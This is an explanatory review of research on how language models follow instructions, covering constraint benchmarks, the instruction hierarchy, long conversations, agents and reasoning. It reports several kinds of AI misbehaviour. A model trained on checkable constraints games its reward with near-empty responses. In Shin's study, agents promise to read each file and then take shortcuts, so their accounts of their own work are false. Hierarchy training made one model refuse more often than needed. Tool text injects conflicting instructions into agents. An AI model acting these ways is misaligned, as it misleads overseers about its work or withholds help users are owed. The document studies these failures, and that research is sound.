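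Training on such checks can push a model much further from the task. Goldstein and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on IFTrain, the training data released with IFBench. After 180 steps, its reward had reached the maximum and its median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and some responses contained little more than the required words or empty headings.

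They then trained the same model on their own data, where most of the reward depends on what each section says. The model did not show this tendency, and its score on LIFT rose from 0.42 to 0.82. But on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints on form, it gained only 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the model trained on IFTrain.

### Misreading a requirement or failing to carry it out

Models can meet many constraints alone that they miss in a list. In Vasileva's tests, models met an exact sentence count essentially every time when it was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across all list lengths. For a set number of paragraphs, the figures were 100% and 40%. A model that misread these instructions would also have failed them alone. It could still represent a constraint less clearly when the prompt contains many others, and pass rates can't show whether it fails for that reason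 or because it loses control while writing.

Other constraints are hard even alone. Grok 4.1 never produced the exact number of characters requested, and the average pass rate for this constraint was 4.5% when there were eight or more constraints. The instruction is clear, but models generate text in tokens, which vary in length, so writing exactly 300 characters requires a model to count units it doesn't handle directly.

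On one of Vasileva's prompts, a response that failed gave far better evidence of understanding than one that passed. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected its mistakes, but its final answer had counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order.

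Models often failed the same task on every attempt, so these failures are not purely random. Models also couldn't always correct them, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better when it checked its work. But a model may occasionally meet a difficult combination of constraints even if it can't do so reliably. In an analysis of 1,168 ComplexIF tasks, 36% were passed by none of the 14 models, yet the models used to build the benchmark had produced a passing response to nearly all of these within eight attempts.

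Better counting and checking would not prevent every failure. In one ComplexIF conversation, the system prompt told the assistant that its knowledge of social media trends ended in early 2023 and to say so when asked about later ones. The user asked for popular hashtags from June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the judged requirements on tone, hashtags and competitors, and included an emoji, but it presented its advice as the latest available. The instruction it broke involved no limit or word count. The model either didn't apply it or gave more weight to what the user wanted.

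## Which instruction wins when two conflict

When Vasileva banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone", no response was right, because the prompt didn't rank one constraint above the other. When instructions from different sources conflict, there usually is a right answer, because developers intend a system message to outrank what the user types, and both to outrank text that a tool returns, such as the contents of a web page.

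When two instructions conflict, a model has to detect that it can't follow both, identify the source of each, and compare the sources. Ordinary requests don't test this ability, because a model that carries out the nearest instruction does well as long as all the instructions agree. Swapping "answer in English" and "answer in French" between the system message and the user message changes the correct language, even though the wording of both instructions stays the same.

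### English or French

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule of priority formally. Start with the set B of all possible responses and go through the sources from the highest priority to the lowest. If C is the set of responses that the next source's instructions allow, then

new B = B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B otherwise

If the system message contains "Only respond in English" and the user then asks for the previous response in French, the model should reply in English, perhaps explaining why it can't switch. The system message limits B to English responses, so the user's request for a French one doesn't change B.

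The model should follow the user whenever the sets overlap. If the system message doesn't mention language, or reads "Answer in English unless the user prefers another language", B still contains French responses, so a user who asks for French should get it. Taken literally, the formula would discard all of a user's instructions if one of them conflicted with the system message. In Guo and colleagues' explanation, the model drops only the conflicting ones, so if the system message requires English, a user who asks for three sentences in French should get three sentences in English.

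Whether two instructions conflict is sometimes unclear. If a developer writes "Only respond in English" and a user asks how to say "good morning" in French, the answer needs a French word, which the developer probably didn't mean to prohibit.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tested the English and French case on Gemma-4-31B-IT, with "Only respond in English" as one line of a longer system message. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came between the system message and the request for French, but never when eight did. When asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered correctly nearly every time. It could recognise the conflict but didn't act on it unprompted, though the separate question made recognition easier by telling the model to look for a conflict.

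### How developers state and teach priority

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. They trained models on synthetic examples to favour system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool outputs. OpenAI later added a role for application developers, ranked below the system and above the user. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a developer who tells the model to act as a maths tutor without giving away answers. If a student asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, the model should help with the factoring and leave the last step to the student.

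The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, sets out this order and gives tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic's published rules for Claude describe a similar ranking, but *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that they explicitly don't make it strict. A test that treats every departure from the order as a failure therefore fits OpenAI's rules better than Anthropic's.

### Control Illusion

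In February 2025, models were still poor at following the system message when the user message conflicted with it. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 in *Control Illusion*, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English and French, capitals and lower case, or at least 300 words and fewer than 50. They put the constraint that should win, the "primary constraint", in the system message, and put the task and the opposing constraint in the user message. Each constraint in a pair was primary half the time.

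With only one constraint in the prompt, the six models followed it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, the models followed the primary one between 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised this rate for all six models on the simpler prompts, but the highest rate was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o.

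A model that always wrote in English, no matter who asked for it, would get the language conflict right half the time, so a rate near 10% is worse than ignoring who gave each instruction. Unless Qwen broke both constraints in most of its responses, it must have tended to follow the user's. But the user's constraint also came last, next to the task, so Qwen may just have followed the nearest instruction.

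Geng and colleagues also measured which constraints the models preferred when both were in the user message and neither had priority. If a model follows one constraint at rate a and the other at rate b, its bias is

(a − b) / (a + b)

which is 0 for no preference and 1 or −1 if the model always chooses the same one. The bias was often larger than 0.5 in size. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out a pair of keywords to including them. On length they disagreed, with Qwen preferring short texts and the smaller Llama long ones. The researchers suggest that the preference for lower case comes from how common it is in training text, which would make it a case of pattern continuation overriding an instruction.

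### Failing to follow and following the wrong instruction

A model can break the higher-priority instruction without obeying the other one. For example, if the system message requires at least 300 words and the user wants fewer than 50, a 120-word response meets neither constraint. Geng and colleagues counted such responses separately and found that they were common even when a model mentioned the conflict. When GPT-4o did so, it followed the system's constraint in 47.9% of responses, the user's in 0.7%, and neither in 51.4%.

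One way to separate the two kinds of failure, used by Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, is to divide a model's score under conflict by its score on the same higher-priority task without a conflict. A model that keeps to a word limit 60% of the time when the user objects, and 80% of the time when nobody does, gets 75%. A result above 100% is a bad sign because it means the model does the task better when told not to.

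Kariyappa and Suh used the models' reasoning traces to find where they went wrong. A model can miss the higher-priority instruction, identify it but rank it wrongly, or rank it correctly but fail to follow it. In one case of the third kind, a model's reasoning included the rule that a code word must not appear in the response, but the response then used the word in a summary of the model's instructions. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke formatting rules in short conversations, it had mostly ranked the instructions wrongly. As the researchers added unrelated exchanges, it more often missed the system's rule entirely. These categories are approximate because a trace isn't a complete record of what the model computed, and a language model sorted the failures.

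### Training models to reason about priority

IHEval, a 2025 benchmark by Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, extended testing from system and user messages to conversation history and tool outputs. It includes prompts whose instructions conflict and prompts whose instructions agree, so it can help to separate failures to prioritize the right instruction from failures to follow an instruction even when nothing conflicts with it.

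In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to think about how instructions relate before answering, then tested them on IHEval. For training, they took 7,192 prompts with a checkable constraint in the system message and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with it. For example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and a user who wants a plan for a cheap, healthy meal now also asks for no special formatting. The model earned a reward if its response met the system message's constraint. The table gives IHEval scores in percent. The reminder is a line in the system message that tells the model to consider how the two messages relate and says that the system message takes precedence.

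| | Qwen3-8B, aligned | Qwen3-8B, conflict | Phi-4-mini, aligned | Phi-4-mini, conflict | Qwen3.6-35B, aligned | Qwen3.6-35B, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reasoning | 78.8 | 25.1 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 87.9 | 42.9 |
| reasoning | 88.5 | 34.8 | 49.2 | 20.2 | 93.6 | 71.1 |
| reasoning and reminder | 89.0 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 20.0 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| the same, after training | 89.9 | 63.5 | 69.8 | 38.3 | 94.8 | 92.5 |

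Training raised Qwen3-8B's score under conflict by 17 points and hardly changed its aligned score, so the model got better at choosing between instructions. Phi-4-mini improved on both scores. If its score under conflict had stayed at the same fraction of its aligned score, it would have reached about 29.6%, so roughly half of its gain under conflict could come from following instructions better in general. The newest model, Qwen3.6, needed little training. The reminder alone raised its score from 71.1% to 91.0%, so it could evidently already apply the rule but often didn't without being told.

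A model that always met the system message's constraint would get the full reward without detecting any conflict, because the check is the same whether or not the user objects to the constraint. This weakens Zheng and colleagues' argument that the conflicting prompts force a model to reason about how the messages relate.

### IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues designed their training data to prevent several shortcuts. Each task pairs an easy instruction from a higher-priority source, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", with a lower-priority message meant to make the model break it. During training, another model writes this message and revises it to exploit the current weaknesses of the model being trained. Because the instructions are easy to follow, a failure is probably due to the conflict. A short program checks the result, so the model can't earn reward by persuading a judge.

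Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Many of these benchmarks test deliberate attempts to get around a rule, so the average is weaker evidence of how the model handles ordinary conflicts between instructions over format or language.

The researchers were most concerned about one shortcut, refusing too much. A model that learns to protect passwords in training might refuse any request that mentions one. They therefore added tasks that look forbidden but aren't, such as a system message that gives a password and states that it isn't confidential. Without these tasks, the trained model resisted conflicting instructions slightly more often (95.7% instead of 94.1%), so a benchmark made up only of conflicts would have ranked it higher. But it scored lower on tests of unnecessary refusal (83.1% instead of 95.0%) and on helpfulness with safety-related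 requests (61.3% instead of 77.3%).

The full training also made GPT-5-Mini somewhat worse at realistic chat requests, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 71% to 66%.

### IH-Benchmark

The broadest recent results come from *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, first published July 2026), which tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. When the system message conflicted with the user's request, models followed the system message in 84.6% of cases on average. When the user's request conflicted with text from a tool, they followed the user in 69.6%. They passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the corresponding tests without a conflict, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

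A model can handle one kind of conflict well and another poorly. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on system–user conflicts but 61.2% when the conflicting text came from a tool. GPT-5.4 scored over 97% on both. The content of the instruction also mattered. When tool text asked for the response in another language, models kept to the user's language only 45.9% of the time, but they resisted requests to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time. McCauley and colleagues say they can't rule out that developers trained models specifically against unauthorised actions. If so, part of the higher score reflects caution about particular actions rather than a general tendency to follow the higher-priority instruction.

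Strengthening the system message with clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised the average pass rate from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the system message also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass, a model now had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so it could fail without having obeyed the user.

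### A rule or a set of cues

These gains could come from a learned rule of priority or from cues that usually go with priority. In most of these tests, the higher-priority message comes first, since the system message precedes the user's and the user's request precedes the tool's output. A model could score well by favoring whichever instruction came earlier. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (May 2025) reports that tuned models used shortcuts of this kind, and distinguished system text from user text by the type of task it contained, or by how close it was to the start of the prompt, instead of by the tokens that mark each role.

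Chen and colleagues' training data removes the first of these cues. They wrote 9,544 prompts in which the system message and the user message each contain an instruction to process the other. For example, the system instruction is to put the user message inside XML tags, and the user instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Swapping the two instructions reverses the right answer, so a model can't learn that one type of task always wins. Training on these prompts raised the ratio of conflict to no-conflict scores by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B on four benchmarks with quite different conflicts. This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than a list of protected formats. But the system message came first in every training prompt, so the rule "apply the first message to the second" would also have given the right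 answer every time.

#### Moving the same words

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept each instruction's wording fixed and changed only its position, its chat role, or a text label naming its source, to separate the effects of the three. They tested 14 open models, most with reasoning both on and off. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time, counting only responses that followed one of them. When the instructions were in separate messages, the first won 23% to 63% of the time.

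The Qwen models gave little priority to instructions in the system role. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models followed it 12% to 42% of the time. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the hierarchy. With the same policy in the developer message, the smaller gpt-oss model followed it in 63% of conflicts and the larger in 76%. However, the smaller model often took no action, and its rate falls to 35% when those responses are included.

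The role does have some effect of its own in gpt-oss. When the policy came last, it won about 88% of the time as a developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as a user message with the same label and wording. But in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an early policy did worse in every model when it was in the system or developer message than when it was labelled user text. Laddha and colleagues point out that the software also puts descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message, which may account for the difference.

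#### Stated priorities

Models do much better when the prompt states the ranking than when they have to infer it from the roles. Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a number and told the model that the lower number takes priority. Among responses that followed either instruction, Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning on, followed the higher-priority one 95% of the time, although it upheld an early system policy only 37% of the time. Geng and colleagues saw something similar in the 2024 models. When they labelled the two constraints and stated in the user message which had priority, the models followed the primary constraint 52% to 81% of the time.

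GPT-5-Mini's results after training on IH-Challenge also suggest that it learned something about particular roles. Its score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user, and from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer. A general rule of following the higher-ranked role should have raised that last score too, unless those conflicts were harder for some other reason. A model that had only learned to give user messages less weight would produce the same pattern.

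A decisive test would use prompts for which following the rule and following the cues lead to different outputs. The table shows four versions of the English and French case and the language each kind of model would use.

| Prompt | First instruction wins | Language named in the system message wins | Rule of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| system message requires English, then the user asks for French | English | English | English |
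| user asks for French, then a system message requires English | French | English | English |
| system message sets English but lets the user choose, then the user asks for French | English | English | French |
| one user message asks for English, then for French, and ranks French higher | English | no prediction | French |

Most benchmarks rely on prompts like the first, where all three models give the same answer. Laddha and colleagues' late policies resemble the second, and their numbered instructions the fourth. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further, with many priority levels that the prompt assigns regardless of position. The third prompt tests whether a higher source can hand a decision to a lower one. McCauley and colleagues describe, but do not test, a similar case in which a system message tells the model to obey an authenticated permission checker.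 To show that training had taught the rule, researchers would train a model only on system–user conflicts and then give it all four prompts, replacing "system" and "user" with unfamiliar role names whose order the prompt defines.

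## Long conversations, tool use and instructions about how to work

In most of the tests so far, the model had to follow an instruction for only one response. Users also give standing instructions, such as to answer in Dutch for the rest of the conversation. As the conversation goes on, the instruction lies further back, and other text competes with it, including the model's own earlier replies, which a next-token predictor tends to continue. The model also has more chances to fail. If it follows a rule with a probability of 99% at each of 50 independent steps, it follows the rule at all 50 only 61% of the time.

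Some instructions tell a model how to do a task, such as "Read each file before you answer." *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) calls these process instructions. A word counter can check whether a response follows "Write under 400 words," but a summary of 50 files may look the same whether the model opened them one by one or ran one command over all of them. To check a process instruction, someone has to look at the tool-call log, the record that software keeps of every action the model requests.

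### Fifty turns with one instruction

The benchmark MultiChallenge (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models for failures such as forgetting an instruction from an earlier turn. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) lists it among tests with conversations of 10 to 12 turns, and uses conversations of up to 50 turns itself. Its constraints come from real chat logs and include using no pronouns and ending every reply with "Thank you for asking". A constraint was kept only if at least 70% of responses broke it when nobody had asked for it, which limited how often models could comply by accident.

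In each of 1,400 conversations, a simulated person asks 50 questions about their day. The model's replies stay in the context, and another language model judges each reply. The table shows the change in percentage points, from the first turn to the last, in the share of replies that met every current constraint.

| Model | One constraint | Three from the start | One, replaced every 10 turns | One, rising to three by turn 21 |
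|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −10.5 | −24.4 | −11.5 | −40.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −16.0 | −33.0 | −7.5 | −50.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −35.5 | −41.5 | −45.5 | −59.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −40.0 | −54.5 | −19.0 | −78.5 |
| average of 11 models | −26.1 | −37.5 | −22.7 | −65.4 |

The last column combines two effects, since those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. The timing of the constraints also matters. When Canaverde and colleagues added a constraint every five turns, models had three to follow from turn 11, and from then on they did worse than models that had received all three at the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new one. The model's own replies could also contribute, because those from before turn 11 are examples of answers that don't follow the newest constraint.

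Each time a new constraint replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't stop models from following an instruction they have just received. Accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn, as one would expect if replies written under earlier rules made models less likely to follow the current rule.

Errors by the judge can't explain the decline. The judge saw only the reply and the constraint, so the length of the conversation shouldn't have affected it. In a separate check, it wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant responses and wrongly passed 0.7% of the others. If a is the true share of compliant replies, the judge should therefore report about

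0.883a + 0.007(1 − a)

which shrinks any change in a to 0.876 of its real size. On these error rates, the average loss of 26 points with one constraint would really be about 30.

Some of the loss could have occurred because the software dropped the oldest part of a conversation, which contained the instruction, when the conversation outgrew the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). This is most likely for GPT-OSS 120B, whose conversations with one constraint averaged 95,000 tokens. In another set of conversations, which added or replaced constraints at random, every current constraint lay within the last 15 turns. Accuracy still fell by an average of 27 points, although later turns may have had more constraints than the first.

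Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall and was the only proprietary model in the test. Larger proprietary models might lose less.

### Failures that come in runs

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, changes and removes constraints, switches topics, and returns to old ones. Each conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row, so its length depends on the model's performance. Across 150 conversations, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every constraint in 14.1 of those turns. Gemini 3.0 Pro lasted 16.4 turns, and the other eight models lasted between 7.9 and 11.8.

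These averages reveal something about how failures are distributed. GPT-5 failed 27% of its turns. If it had failed each turn independently with probability q = 0.27, then on average

- its first failure would come at turn 1/q, or about 3.7
- its first run of three failures would end at turn (1/q³ − 1)/(1 − q), or about 68.

When Jia and colleagues ended conversations at the first failure, GPT-5 lasted at least seven turns on average, but it reached three failures in a row after 19 turns. Its failures therefore started later than independent failures would, and then came close together. The conversations may get harder as they go on, or a difficult constraint may keep applying and cause several failures. A failed reply could also act as a bad example for the next one.

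All ten models recovered from a failed turn less than 30% of the time. The stopping rule lowers this figure, because every conversation it ends includes two failed chances to recover. The effect is largest for weak models, since their conversations are short. The rule also affects the survival curves, which show the share of conversations still running at each turn. The curves fell most steeply at turns 4–5 and 11–12, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a shared limit on the complexity that models can manage. But no conversation can end before its third turn, so the rule delays the early failures and helps to produce the first drop, though it doesn't explain the second.

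### Why shorter conversations show no decline

In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. SEQUOR differs in the range of lengths it tests and in who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them when Xu and colleagues built the benchmark, so the model under test never has to continue from its own mistakes. In SEQUOR and EvolIF, a model that drops a rule at turn 6 has that reply in its context at turn 7.

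ComplexIF's constraints are also hard from the start. Models met only 37.5% of them on average, which leaves less room for a decline. Researchers could test which difference matters by rerunning SEQUOR with a strong model's compliant replies in place of the tested model's own. If accuracy then held steady for 50 turns, the original decline would come mainly from models copying their own lapses. If accuracy still fell, distance from the instruction would be the more likely cause.

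*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) separates the effect of conversation length from that of changing intent more directly. Repeating earlier turns made the conversation longer without changing the user's intent, and accuracy stayed about the same as with four turns. Replacing the repeated turns with further changes of intent lowered accuracy. However, a repeated turn contains nothing new to compete with the instruction, and it may even serve as a reminder. The experiment therefore shows that extra turns can be harmless, but not that 50 turns on different subjects would be.

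### Tool use

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching files or running code, and receives the results as further text. It has to keep following its instructions as this text accumulates, and many of those instructions specify which tools to use and in what order. AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark, applies constraint checks to agents, and according to Shin, the best success rate on it was below 30%. On CCTU, a 2026 benchmark, no model scored above 20% when strict adherence to the constraints was required.

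These scores can't be compared directly with IFEval scores, because agent prompts tend to be longer and a strict score requires the response to follow every instruction in the prompt.

### Promises and tool-call logs

Shin tested whether models follow a procedure after agreeing to it. The model receives 50 files and tools for reading them, including one that reads many files in a single call. A typical instruction is to open each file individually with the reading tool, without scripts or other agents. Shin scores what the model writes and what the log shows separately, and defines the compliance gap as

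gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees − share in which it complies

The main experiment had 240 sessions, ten for each combination of six models and four ways of framing the request. Shin describes the default framing as "check these files". Of the other three, one includes the phrase "as a senior auditor", one mentions a deadline tomorrow, and one includes the instruction "do NOT batch read". The table gives compliance rates in percent.

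| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | Deadline | Senior auditor | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

With the default framing, the models agreed to the procedure at least 90% of the time overall, but none of them followed it in any session. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and used a shortcut in all ten. In a further experiment, a single correction from the user made the models comply in all 30 sessions.

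#### How strong the evidence is

What the main result of 0% means depends on the default prompt. If the prompt only asked the model to check the files, a batched call broke no instruction, and the 0% is a baseline for what models do when left to choose. Claude's promises suggest that the prompt did specify a method. But four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time when told not to batch, so the result shows at most that models often override a procedure when the prompt doesn't rule out the shortcut. GPT-4o and Llama usually batched even when told not to.

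Shin attributes this to training that rewards the text a model writes and not the actions it takes, so models learn to take the easiest route to a good-looking answer. But compliance was far higher with a deadline than without one, although a deadline should make shortcuts more attractive. The framings may have differed in other ways, such as how clearly they stated the procedure.

When Shin removed the tools that allowed shortcuts, compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. This shows that most of the models could do the task file by file, but it is little evidence that they were using the instruction, because a model that ignored it would also have to read files individually without those tools.

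A privacy task avoids this problem. The model had to scan documents for personal data and mask it before analysing them, without a batch tool. Models followed the full sequence in only 4% of sessions, but they complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards helpful, detailed text. That fits the results, but he didn't measure the rewards. Models may also give reasons without being asked, and a control without the instruction would show how much of the 97% the instruction produced.

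Shin also argues that the gap is inevitable, but his proof shows only that training doesn't favor compliance when the reward depends on the text alone. Two models that write the same text then earn the same reward, even if only one followed the procedure. That doesn't mean training will produce the model that didn't follow it. The argument also doesn't apply where developers reward actions as well as text, which is the remedy Shin proposes.

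His claim that nobody can detect the gap from text alone has a sounder basis, since an observer can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. Nine volunteers who saw only the text agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing among the three labels would probably have identified a few, so the volunteers may have leaned towards suspicion. Language models given the same texts were right 40% to 53% of the time on average.

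The gap is also an imperfect measure of how often a model agrees and then fails to comply. A model that agrees in half of its sessions and complies only in the other half has a gap of zero, although it never complies after agreeing. Reporting compliance among only the sessions in which the model agreed would be better.

The study is good evidence that an agent's description of its own work can be false, and that the only way to check it is to read the log. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens now, because it has a single author, most results come from five to ten runs per condition, and none of the six models is newer than 2025.

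### What OpenAI has disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model for long-horizon tasks had acted against its instructions. This is evidence that the problem continues in models newer than those Shin tested, but a single account can't show how often it occurs.

### Grasping, retaining and weighing an instruction

A model may break a standing instruction because it failed to interpret it correctly, lost track of it, or gave it too little weight against finishing the task. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) concludes that failures over several turns often come from weak control over things like which instructions take priority, and not only from missing knowledge.

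Little of the decline in SEQUOR comes from models misunderstanding the constraints. These were the same at turn 50 as at turn 1, so a model that misread them should have failed from the beginning. In Shin's experiments, the models that complied after one correction could evidently understand what the user wanted.

In SEQUOR, accuracy recovered whenever the user stated a new rule, which fits better with the model having lost the old instruction. But a new rule is both easier to find in the context and more prominent, so accuracy could also recover if the model still represented the old rule and gave it less and less weight. Models do seem to lose instructions entirely in some cases, judging by the reasoning traces Kariyappa and Suh examined from a Qwen model in long conversations.

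For Shin's sessions, weight seems the most likely explanation, at least where the model had just agreed to read each file individually, because the instruction was recent and the model had repeated it. But the promise is weak evidence that the model understood. "Yes, I will read each file individually" is the text that usually follows such a request, so a model could produce it by pattern continuation without forming any state that guides its later actions. The model's behaviour under "do NOT batch read" is better evidence, because that wording changed what it did.

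Researchers could test whether an agent breaks a rule because it has lost the rule or because it gives the rule less weight. They would tell the agent to read files individually, then separately vary how much unrelated work comes before the files and whether there are 5 files or 50. Before the agent starts reading, they would ask a copy of it which rules apply. If compliance falls as the amount of earlier work grows and the copy can no longer state the rule, the model has lost it. If the copy states the rule correctly but compliance falls as the number of files grows, the model is probably giving the rule less weight as following it takes more work. They would also need to count how many files the agent reads individually before its first shortcut, because even a small, constant risk of a lapse at each file would make complete compliance rarer with 50 files than with 5.

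## What reasoning, constrained decoding and steering add

When a model encodes a rule but doesn't follow it, developers have options besides further training. They can let the model reason before it answers, which makes more use of abilities it already has. They can also use constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the rule, or steering, which changes the model's activations while it generates text.

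### Reasoning before the answer

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked 15 models to think step by step before answering and compared this with answering directly. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval constraints met for 13 of the 14 models they counted. Llama-3-8B's share fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed (90.6% to 90.2%). On ComplexBench, whose instructions combine constraints that depend on one another, every model did worse with reasoning.

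Li and colleagues read the responses to find out why. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when a model planned its content carefully but did not keep to a word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke the rule, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

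They suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the constraint. When a model generates a token, each attention head distributes weights that add up to one over the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues averaged the weight on the tokens that state the constraints, counting only the steps at which the model writes its answer, and calculated

drop = average weight without reasoning − average weight with reasoning

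The drop was positive in most cases, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it was larger on average where reasoning had made the response worse. Some drop is inevitable because the reasoning adds many tokens that share the same total weight. A model that restates the constraint in its reasoning can also read it from there. The larger drop in failed cases is better evidence, because the length of the reasoning had no meaningful relation to success, but it is still only a correlation.

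Li and colleagues tried four remedies: putting corrected examples of typical failures in the prompt, having the model review its reasoning and answer, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. The table gives IFEval scores in percent for three of the models.

| | No reasoning | Reasoning | With examples | With review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
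|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |

Review helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench. Compared with reasoning on every prompt, the classifier gave the most consistent gains, but most models still scored lower on IFEval with it than without reasoning.

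### Familiar problems with changed conditions

Reasoning can also lead a model to replace the user's request with a more familiar one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed the conditions of well-known maths problems and puzzles to make 164 new questions. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and solved the usual Fibonacci problem. Another question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which a model treated as a typo.

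Qwen3-32B solved 67.7% of the puzzles with reasoning off, but only 37.2% with it on. Yet it recognised the changed conditions more often with reasoning on (96.3% of the time, compared with 84.2%), according to a language model that judged the opening paragraphs of each response. Qwen3-32B evidently often identified the changed condition but then didn't apply it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well in both modes, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved more puzzles than its non-reasoning counterpart.

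This resembles pattern continuation, except that the model continues a familiar solution instead of a familiar sentence. But suspecting a mistake is sometimes reasonable, since a user who sends a famous puzzle with one odd word may well have mistyped it. Jang and colleagues therefore added hints, such as a note that the question contained no errors. On altered competition problems, the best hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7%. Cutting off the reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised it further, to 51.5%, but lowered accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

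### Why later studies found gains

Later studies found that reasoning could help a great deal, as it did for the Qwen3.5 models on ComplexIF. The findings differ partly because the studies used different constraints. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested nine open models on IFEval with their built-in reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the five Qwen3 models did slightly worse, by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while three of the four Hunyuan models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points and the other didn't change. Although the average scores changed little, between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

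Reasoning helped with constraints that require planning across the whole response, such as a word count or a number of placeholders. It hurt with constraints on exact form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase, which a single stray token can violate. Qwen3 models gained 5.3 points on planning and lost 8.5 on exact form. Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models is partly a result of that choice. The Hunyuan models are a better test, and all four showed the same split, gaining 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and losing 5.3 to 9.6 on exact form.

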